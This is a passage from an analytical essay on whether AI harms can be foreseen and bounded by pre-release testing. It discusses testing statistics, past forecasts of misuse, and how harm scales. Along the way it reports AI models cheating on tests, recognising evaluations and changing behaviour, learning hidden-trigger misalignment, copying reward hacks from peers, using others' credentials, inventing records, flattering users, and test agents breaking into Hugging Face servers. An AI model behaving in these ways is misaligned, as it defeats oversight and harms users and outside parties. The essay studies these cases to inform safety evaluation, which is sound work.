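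However, Anthropic discovered the skill before general release and first gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could repair their software. Although the case is good evidence that developers cannot predict an important ability from the previous model, it gives little reason to think they cannot find it in time.

### The weakness in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is authentic. Its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers and had entered it in a US government competition to choose new standards. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

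Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of the keys in HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, while working with one Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real systems at risk. Longer keys could have restored the lost security but would have made the scheme too inefficient to compete, and its designers withdrew it.

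Cryptographers were impressed but had reservations. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the result very meaningful but notes that it came from using familiar tools more thoroughly, without fundamentally new mathematics. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. The model was probably not far ahead of the best human experts on this problem.

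That makes HAWK a weak example of superhuman ability but still a good test of premise 2. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, a careful developer could easily have predicted that it might find flaws in cryptographic schemes, but not that it could halve the strength of HAWK's keys, because nobody knew the weakness existed. By June, Anthropic was sharing the attack with HAWK's designers.

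Checking such entries can also be slow. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run the code against a smaller version of the scheme, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that a week of the model's work on the weakened AES attack was correct. Cryptography Engineering warns that models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. A developer who wanted a full list of what a model could do in cryptography alone would need many months of experts' time.

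A list of broad categories is therefore possible, and it is useful for deciding what to test. But it doesn't show how good the model is in each category, and the possible harm depends heavily on that. By Anthropic's account, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year before the HAWK result. "May find flaws in cryptographic schemes" would cover both a model that had just learned to break a classroom cipher and Mythos Preview. So premise 2 is right about abilities at the level of detail that a bound requires.

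## What testing before release can and cannot show

Premise 3 is that tests before release cannot show that severe failures are rare enough. If it is false, an incomplete list of abilities matters much less, because a developer could try to estimate how often severe failures occur from a large sample of requests. A seed merchant can similarly test a batch by planting a few hundred seeds, without listing everything that might go wrong with them. If nearly all of them sprout, the rest of the batch is probably good too.

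### Tests of ability and tests of behaviour

A test of ability measures what a model can do when the tester tries to help it succeed, for example by giving an agent good tools and many attempts to break into a simulated network. A test of behaviour measures what a model tends to do in a given situation, such as whether it refuses to help with a fraud or reports that it could not finish a job. Developers need both, since a model that could write a convincing scam email might refuse almost every request for one.

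In both kinds of test, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. An agent that breaks into the network has the ability to do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more computation, as AISI found when it raised its token limits. A single harmful answer proves that a model can give one, but testers can't tell from a hundred harmless answers how rare harmful ones are.

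Even a success can mislead if the model cheated. AISI gave five leading models security tasks with explicit rules, running each model 475 times, and found cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that finds the answer online gets credit for a skill it may not have. For a developer trying to limit harm, overestimating a model's ability in this way is less dangerous than missing an ability altogether.

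### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails on a proportion *p* of requests, and that a tester picks *n* requests at random. The chance that the model handles one of them properly is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it handles all of them properly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. We want the largest failure rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore

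*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a run of *n* clean tests would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is an upper limit with 95% confidence. The table applies the rule to a model that receives a billion requests a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
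| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

As with the physicists' limit on the collider's risk, the true rate could be zero. Many failures are also trivial. Three hundred thousand clumsy translations a day would annoy people without endangering anyone. The rule becomes a serious obstacle when a single failure could be disastrous, because the developer would then need an impractical number of tests to show that the rate is low enough.

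Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the same obstacle for safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl present this standard as a model for AI in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing cannot establish such a low failure rate. They calculated that a program that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length, if we know nothing else about it.

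Aircraft software nevertheless has an excellent record. Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under the industry's main standard. Engineers achieve this by examining the program as well as running it. They review the source code, trace the paths the program can take, and sometimes prove that part of it is correct.

Reviewers can't check a large neural network by reading its source code, as they can with aircraft software, because training distributes the network's behaviour over billions of weights. Researchers have proved exact properties of a 300-neuron network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but such proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers of language models therefore have to rely on tests more than aircraft manufacturers do.

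### Requests that nobody tested

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that testers draw them from the same mix of requests the model will receive in use. The shop owner can come close to this by testing the agent on randomly chosen updates from last year's records. If it handles 10,000 of them without deleting a page, the owner can be fairly confident that it will delete a page in fewer than three of every 10,000 updates next year, provided the work stays the same.

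The developer of a general-purpose model can't draw such a sample, because most of the requests don't exist yet. Suppose the tests represent everything except a share *q* of future requests. The failure rate in use is then

(1 − *q*) × (rate on the kinds tested) + *q* × (rate on the others)

Tests that find no failures limit the failure rate only for the kinds of requests tested. A developer who knows nothing about the other requests has to allow for the model failing on all of them, so the upper limit on the overall failure rate is roughly 3/*n* + *q*, where *n* is the number of tests and *q* is the share of requests that are of untested kinds. If that share is one in a thousand, the limit can't fall below 0.1%, however many tests the model passes. To lower it, the developer would have to know more about what people will ask.

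Some users will look for failures. An attacker can try thousands of phrasings and keep the one that works, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker will achieve. A small change may be enough to make a model comply. Levy and Perl cite work by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request switched leading models between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time.

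Longer conversations create more combinations to test. In November 2026 Anthropic argued that refusal rates on single prompts may not show how models behave in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might answer properly at first, then supply harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context. A developer could therefore test many opening questions and learn very little about later replies.

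The evaluation gap is the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its performance in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release became harder during 2025, partly because models more often exploited loopholes in tests and distinguished tests from real use. They warn that developers could miss dangerous abilities as a result.

### Models that recognise tests

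A language model's output depends on everything in its prompt, which may include signs that the situation is artificial, such as a tool that returns inconsistent data. If training has linked those signs with tests, the model may behave differently in a test that contains them than it would in ordinary use.

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI finds that this recognition increases with each generation of its models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), so a new generation may recognize a test that the previous one did not. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within a few months. Government testers are also concerned about a wider trend, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming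 harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening.

Anthropic examines a model's internal activity as well as its text for signs that the model recognises it is being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

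In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared the results of a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the obvious fear that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in 57 to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5 to 24% of the real ones. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. Infobae adds that Hsu and Arnesen matched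 the test cases to the real ones only approximately.

A smaller experiment found the effect that people usually fear: a model behaved better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, then added one line to the prompt saying that it was a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one situation, and peralice calls it very tentative.

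The evidence so far suggests that when a model recognises it is being tested, its score can rise or fall, depending on the model and on what the test appears to measure. Developers therefore can't correct for the effect with a standard adjustment. They also can't treat a test score as an upper limit on harm, because it may understate the harm.

### Failures that spread beyond their source

Testers have to choose what to test, and they usually choose areas close to where they expect problems. Two sets of experiments found problems far from their cause.

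In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without disclosing it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

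When Betley and colleagues changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the hostile answers disappeared. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause them. The model seems to have learned something more general from the examples in which the assistant deceived the user.

In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a particular trigger, and the fine-tuned model gave hostile answers only when that trigger was present. A tester who did not know about the trigger could have asked thousands of ordinary questions without seeing a hostile answer. The rule of three would then have given a very low upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would have been valid only for questions without the trigger.

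A model can also pick up bad behaviour while it works, with no further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) demonstrated this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which rejected every correct solution. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially for the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by having its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

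Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents access to a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

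Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and none of it was labelled "accepted". One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Cheating sometimes carried over to later problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. In the large networks, however, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

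Many of the agents may have thought cheating was allowed, because one sentence in the team instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, with no cheat to copy. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and began with a planted cheat, and every task was a programming problem. They give little reason to think that agents would copy an act of sabotage. Not every model went along with the cheating, either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

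The gap between 7% and 94% is still a serious problem for critics of premise 3. The agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating in both conditions. A developer who had tested the model carefully, but only on its own, would have had an accurate figure for lone agents and no reason to expect anything like the figure for teams.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues offer a partial way around the rule of three. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses in a test, which would normally count as a pass, might still produce a harmful answer one time in ten thousand. They measure that chance for each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. These measurements can show that two models with equally clean test records differ greatly in how likely they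 are to produce harmful answers.

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or more than 99.99%. Yet a tester who tried a hundred of those queries once each would see no harmful answers 99% of the time.

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query in a large deployment using extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They assume that the chances for the worst queries follow a regular pattern. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a 10⁻² chance (1%) and the worst of 100,000 a 10⁻¹ chance (10%). In practice, they fit the pattern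 to the ten worst queries in the test set.

Tests of the method on Claude models used automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

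This is an advance because it can warn a developer about a failure that has not yet occurred in any test. It would yield a bound if real queries came from the same source as the test queries, the pattern held for much larger numbers of queries, and the developer added a margin for the usual errors. Jones and colleagues assume the first condition, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new applications. They checked the second only up to a thousandfold increase. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, which they did not test because checking the answer would have cost too much.

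### Statistical certificates

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI systems roughly as they certify aircraft. A public authority would first choose an acceptable failure rate and specify the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then have to show, by a published statistical procedure, that the system's failure rate was no higher. Levy and Perl rightly insist that the acceptable rate is a moral and political choice that somebody should make openly.

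The procedure starts with an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. The tester makes many small random changes to it, such as adding glare, and each time records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these confidence scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the sample. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The procedure doesn't require access to the system's weights.

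The method's estimates for the 300-neuron aircraft network were within 1% of exact calculations. On language models, the confidence scores often failed the check for a normal distribution when researchers introduced random typing errors into sentences. Although the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, Levy and Perl accept that a regulator could not certify them. An error of that size is small compared with the experiment's failure rates of about 6%, but it is more than a million times larger than a rate of one in a billion.

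Levy and Perl calculate the margin for sampling error with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which they say developers can use to work out in advance how many samples they need. For a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the answer is ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. At a million photographs a second, that would take more than 70,000 years. Levy and Perl concede that the formula is conservative, and a sharper one would need far fewer samples, but the rule of three suggests the number would still run into billions unless the tester made further assumptions.

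A certificate of this kind would provide a bound for a system with one well-defined job, such as, perhaps, a braking camera. The failure rate being certified would have to be less extreme, the samples representative, and the inputs within the certified range. The certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or situations outside that range, which are the main worries about a general-purpose model. Levy and Perl list the governance of such models among the problems they have not solved.

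### Checks after release

The most direct way to sample real use is to do so after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes that auditors monitor systems throughout their life cycle and continually estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated requirement. The rule of three works much better with samples of real use. If auditors inspected three million randomly chosen requests from one day's use and found no failures, they could say with 95% confidence that that day's failure rate was below one in a million.

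That would be a bound if the auditors could recognise a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that this is often difficult. The correct answer may not be known for months, if ever, and safety researchers still tend to assume that they know unsafe behaviour when they see it. Even a precise question can have two answers. When critics accused COMPAS of racial bias, its developer used the same data to argue that the program satisfied a different definition of fairness.

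A bound on one day's failure rate applies to the next day only if the system is used in similar ways. More importantly for premise 3, the evidence comes too late to protect the first people a failure harms. A staged release can reduce their number, but it helps little if the first failure is a catastrophe.

Developers can also search for failures instead of sampling requests. OpenAI now gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour in its models. Infobae reports that these audits have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records without telling the user. A search can find in an afternoon failures that random sampling would miss for years. But its results depend on the auditor's access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* explains. If a search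 finds nothing, the developer cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, as the rule of three allows for random samples. For this reason, OpenAI combines searches with fixed tests and monitoring. It can use all of them as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### What tests do establish

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often leading models cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings.

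The models faced the same scenarios, and a difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to be luck. A company choosing a model to run unsupervised would be foolish to ignore it. The results also show that current methods can avoid a high rate of cheating, so customers and regulators can demand a low one. A developer can repeat the same scenarios on its next model to see whether cheating has become more common.

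The cheating ranking may not carry over to other faults. Gray Swan also measured how often attackers could take control of a model within 15 attempts by hiding instructions in the material it was given. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, although another Google model had come last for cheating. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

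The percentages are much less reliable than the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's tests and in none of the 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. On a benchmark that peralice helped to build, it cheated about 30% of the time. All three figures may be correct, since each covers a different set of opportunities to cheat, but none is a general cheating rate for Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% needs particular care because, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that this model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

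Whether a rate is low enough depends on the harm. The shop owner could accept an agent that cut corners on 0.8% of translations, and could confirm the figure with a few thousand updates from the shop's own records. So premise 3 is false for many ordinary failures in a fixed job, but true for severe failures in a system that anyone can use for anything. For those failures, the acceptable rate is far below what a practical number of tests can establish, and nobody thought to test many of the requests that matter.

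## How well harms have been foreseen so far

Premise 2 concerns a model's uses as well as its abilities, so it matters how well people can predict those uses. Enough forecasts have become testable since 2019 to give a rough answer. The dates of the forecasts matter because people tend to remember having expected a harm once it is well known.

### Fake text

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI released the model in stages so that it could study the risks of each size before publishing the next. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest in November.

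OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse" up to that point. The company had found people discussing the model's use for spam and phishing, but no working code and no actual cases. Few people seem to have wanted to use the model in the ways OpenAI feared, although it was capable of some of them. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

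A warning can prevent the harm it describes, which makes the forecast look wrong. This probably isn't what happened with GPT-2, because anyone could download the model after November 2019. Several outside researchers also rebuilt it in whole or in part during that year, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own computers, which let it monitor how people used the model. It had designed its defences mainly around dangers such as political disinformation, but it caught hundreds of people attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products, according to OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*. The company had not anticipated some of this misuse and had underestimated how common the rest would be, including spam, which it had listed as a possible misuse in 2019.

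The propaganda forecast in 2019 eventually appeared. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) reports that the company had shut down several covert campaigns, including a Russian one that posted short political comments on Telegram. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes a Chinese operation that had placed anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets, which the report calls the first success of its kind that the company had observed. So the forecast was right about the type of misuse but roughly five years early. The true gap may be shorter, since OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service.

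### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum named misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and said that AI was amplifying it. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that there would be no wave of AI-driven misinformation. After the American election, they checked this prediction against all 78 cases of AI use that *WIRED* magazine had collected from that year's elections around the world.

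In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan found that 39 of the 78 cases involved no attempt to deceive anyone. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making a similar fake without AI at no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, which found "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or none, seven times as often as AI-generated material.

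The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made it said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. AI had therefore made such a recording hundreds of times cheaper, but the price of a voice actor had never stopped people from making one. PolitiFact also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said AI did not drive the two big falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

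This evidence has limits. Kapoor and Narayanan were checking their own prediction, a database of known fakes omits any that nobody detected, and a count of fakes doesn't measure how many votes they changed. But it would be surprising if 39 deceptive items, most of them easy to make without AI, had decided elections in several countries and left no sign of it.

It is less clear why the forecast failed. Kapoor and Narayanan think the bottleneck is distribution, since AI makes a lie easier to produce but no easier to put in front of people who will believe it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation. Influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote their own side, to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If that is right, the calm of 2024 is less reassuring about groups with no reputation to lose, such as foreign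 intelligence services.

Four of the 78 cases were financial scams that used a politician's face, and Kapoor and Narayanan set these aside as a separate problem. Fraud may be where fake voices and videos have done more damage. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the AI100 panel notes that Americans' reported losses to internet crime rose 26% in 2025 to nearly $21 billion, and attributes much of the rise to AI. I treat that attribution with caution.

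 The FBI had recorded a larger rise, of 33%, the year before, so losses grew more slowly just as the fakes became more convincing.

### Dependence, flattery and sexual images

Three harms to ordinary users seemed to arrive with little warning. In each case somebody had given one.

People have formed attachments to chatbots since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he described his alarm at how quickly sensible people became emotionally involved with it. In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a list of 21 risks from language models, which included people treating a chatbot as human and relying on it too much. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had around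 800 million weekly users, so this amounts to roughly 1.2 million people.

Despite the early warnings, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that most safety frameworks still leave out harms that develop over a long relationship with a chatbot. The frameworks have concentrated on false statements and offensive output, which a tester can find in a single reply. In a study the report describes, Renwen Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 35,000 conversation excerpts shared by users of Replika, a companion app. They found harms such as harassment and encouragement of self-harm, and some users went along with the chatbot because they had come to trust it.

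The warning about flattery was more precise. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that training a model on human approval could produce a "sycophant", which does whatever earns praise. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured the effect in December 2022 and found that larger models were more likely to tell users what they already believed. Yet in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. Some of its testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but users in a small trial had liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

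Infobae reports that in an experiment published in *Science* in 2026, people who talked to a flattering chatbot became less willing to settle a conflict and surer that they were right, yet they preferred its answers. A company that relies on customers' ratings will therefore tend to miss this fault, or even make it worse.

Fake sexual images of real people were hardly a surprise. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. Public debate nevertheless focused on elections. The AI100 panel reports that fake intimate images increased by 1,600%, or seventeenfold, between 2023 and 2025.

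Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. It was foreseeable in 2019 that better image models would lead to more such images. But the number of victims depended on a company's decision to put the tool in front of hundreds of millions of people with weak safeguards, which was much harder to predict.

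### How fast hacking improved

Forecasters who expected too little from AI have also been wrong. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan listed errors in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity because they had given too little weight to jaggedness, the unevenness in ability that lets a model excel at hacking while remaining mediocre at other jobs.

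They had also been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to harm during development and testing. Both admissions follow from an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. One of the models involved had not yet been released, so a limit set just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

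All three mistakes made AI look safer than it was. Kapoor and Narayanan deserve credit for publishing them, and their admissions carry extra weight because they are leading critics of the five-premise argument. They also predicted that dangerous behaviour would become visible while it was still fairly harmless, and they maintain that this prediction has held up. The agents in these incidents did little serious damage and were bad at hiding what they had done. This is encouraging, but any agents that hid their actions well would have gone unnoticed, so they could not count as evidence for or against the prediction.

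The evidence available in 2025 could easily have supported optimism about the risk of hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October, reported no sign that the company's models gave attackers new offensive abilities. Six months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking skills. OpenAI had accurately described what criminals were doing with its products, but their activity turned out to be a poor guide to what the next models could do.

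Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, had come closer. In an interview recorded in July 2025, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he warned that AI was automating both attack and defence in software, and that whoever gained this capability first would have a large but temporary advantage. He did not say when models would reach a particular level. He also doubted that anyone could predict AI's wider consequences with much confidence, and compared the task to foreseeing capitalism from the year 1500.

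Warnings about hacking, however, have a poor record. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) points out that American officials and experts have been predicting a catastrophic cyberattack for thirty years, and sees the same pattern in AI companies' current warnings. A person who dismissed every such prediction would have been mostly right so far, but would have badly underestimated what AI models could do by April 2026.

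### What incident counts can show

Individual cases are easy to pick selectively, so a complete record would help. The closest available is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The 2024 figure was 56.4% higher than the 2023 figure, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The OECD, which automatically collects news reports in several languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026.

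The 55% rise in reported incidents does not measure how much more dangerous AI became, because the number of people using it also grew very quickly over the same period. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, so incidents per user may well have fallen. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* also links the rise in reports to wider deployment.

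The database also relies on public media reports, so its counts probably miss many cases, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* explains. Its editors keep revising the totals for past years. Its coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events, and gradual harms, such as a person withdrawing from friends in favour of a chatbot, rarely make the news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) adds that coverage of some themes comes and goes.

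Even a perfect count of incidents would be a poor measure of how much harm there is, because one incident can be a single insulting reply or millions of sexual images. The databases are more useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had been watching for.

### Which way the errors run

The AI100 panel concluded in November 2026 that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be today. Smith reports that the panel expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues. The panel reached its conclusion in hindsight, and it covers AI's successes as well as its harms, but the project's own history supports it. Its 2021 report discussed four pressing dangers: too much faith in technical fixes, statistical judgements in the justice system, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. Cybersecurity, which the 2026 panel names as a major area of risk,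 was not among them.

Forecasts have erred in both directions. In recent years, forecasts of model capabilities have mostly been too low, as AISI's were for security tasks. Forecasts of dramatic public harm, such as a stolen election, have mostly been too high or too early. Some people foresaw private harms, but companies and governments gave those harms less attention than they deserved. No simple correction, such as doubling or halving every risk estimate, would therefore work.

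These are only a few famous cases, and forecasts that came true without attracting much attention are easy to forget. Counting a harm as foreseen if anyone mentioned it is also a generous test, because so many people have issued warnings about AI that someone has probably mentioned almost any harm. A developer who had Weidinger's list of 21 risks in 2021 would have known most of the right categories, including fraud and emotional dependence, but would have had no way to tell which of them would affect millions of people by 2025.

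Premise 2 is therefore too pessimistic if it means that nobody can name the broad kinds of harm in advance, but it is much stronger as a claim about their timing and size. Forecasters have so far been far better at identifying which harms to include in an expected-harm calculation than at estimating the numbers it needs.

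## How harm could reach a large scale

Premise 4 is that some of the unlisted or untested behaviour could do harm on a large scale. Most failures of AI systems affect only the person using them. A bad recipe from a chatbot, for example, might spoil one meal. A failure endangers thousands of people only if something multiplies its effects, and several features of AI systems could do that.

### How a small failure grows

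Even if a model was expensive to develop, anyone who has its weights can run another copy for the price of the computing time. A criminal gang that wants a thousand skilled hackers has to recruit and trust a thousand people, but if a model could do the work, the gang would only have to rent more chips.

Broad access increases the number of people who might misuse a system. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users wanted to do something terrible with it, that would be 800 people. Most of them would probably lack the skill to succeed, but a capable model might supply some of it.

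Agents also work fast, often with nobody watching, so an agent running overnight can repeat a mistake until morning. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the result. A backup would restore the online shop's catalogue, but the owner can't take back a customer database once strangers have copied it.

The same features also help spread fixes. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct every copy at once, which no employer could do with a thousand badly trained employees.

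### A thousand copies of one flaw

Copies of a model share its flaws, which makes their failures more dangerous than the average failure rate suggests. Suppose a thousand shops each use an agent to update their catalogues, and each agent has a 1% chance of deleting its shop's catalogue on any given day. On average, ten shops a day would lose their catalogues, but a shared flaw could make many more lose them on the same day.

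If the errors are independent, the daily number stays fairly close to ten. It will be between 4 and 16 on about 96% of days, and above 18 on less than 1%.

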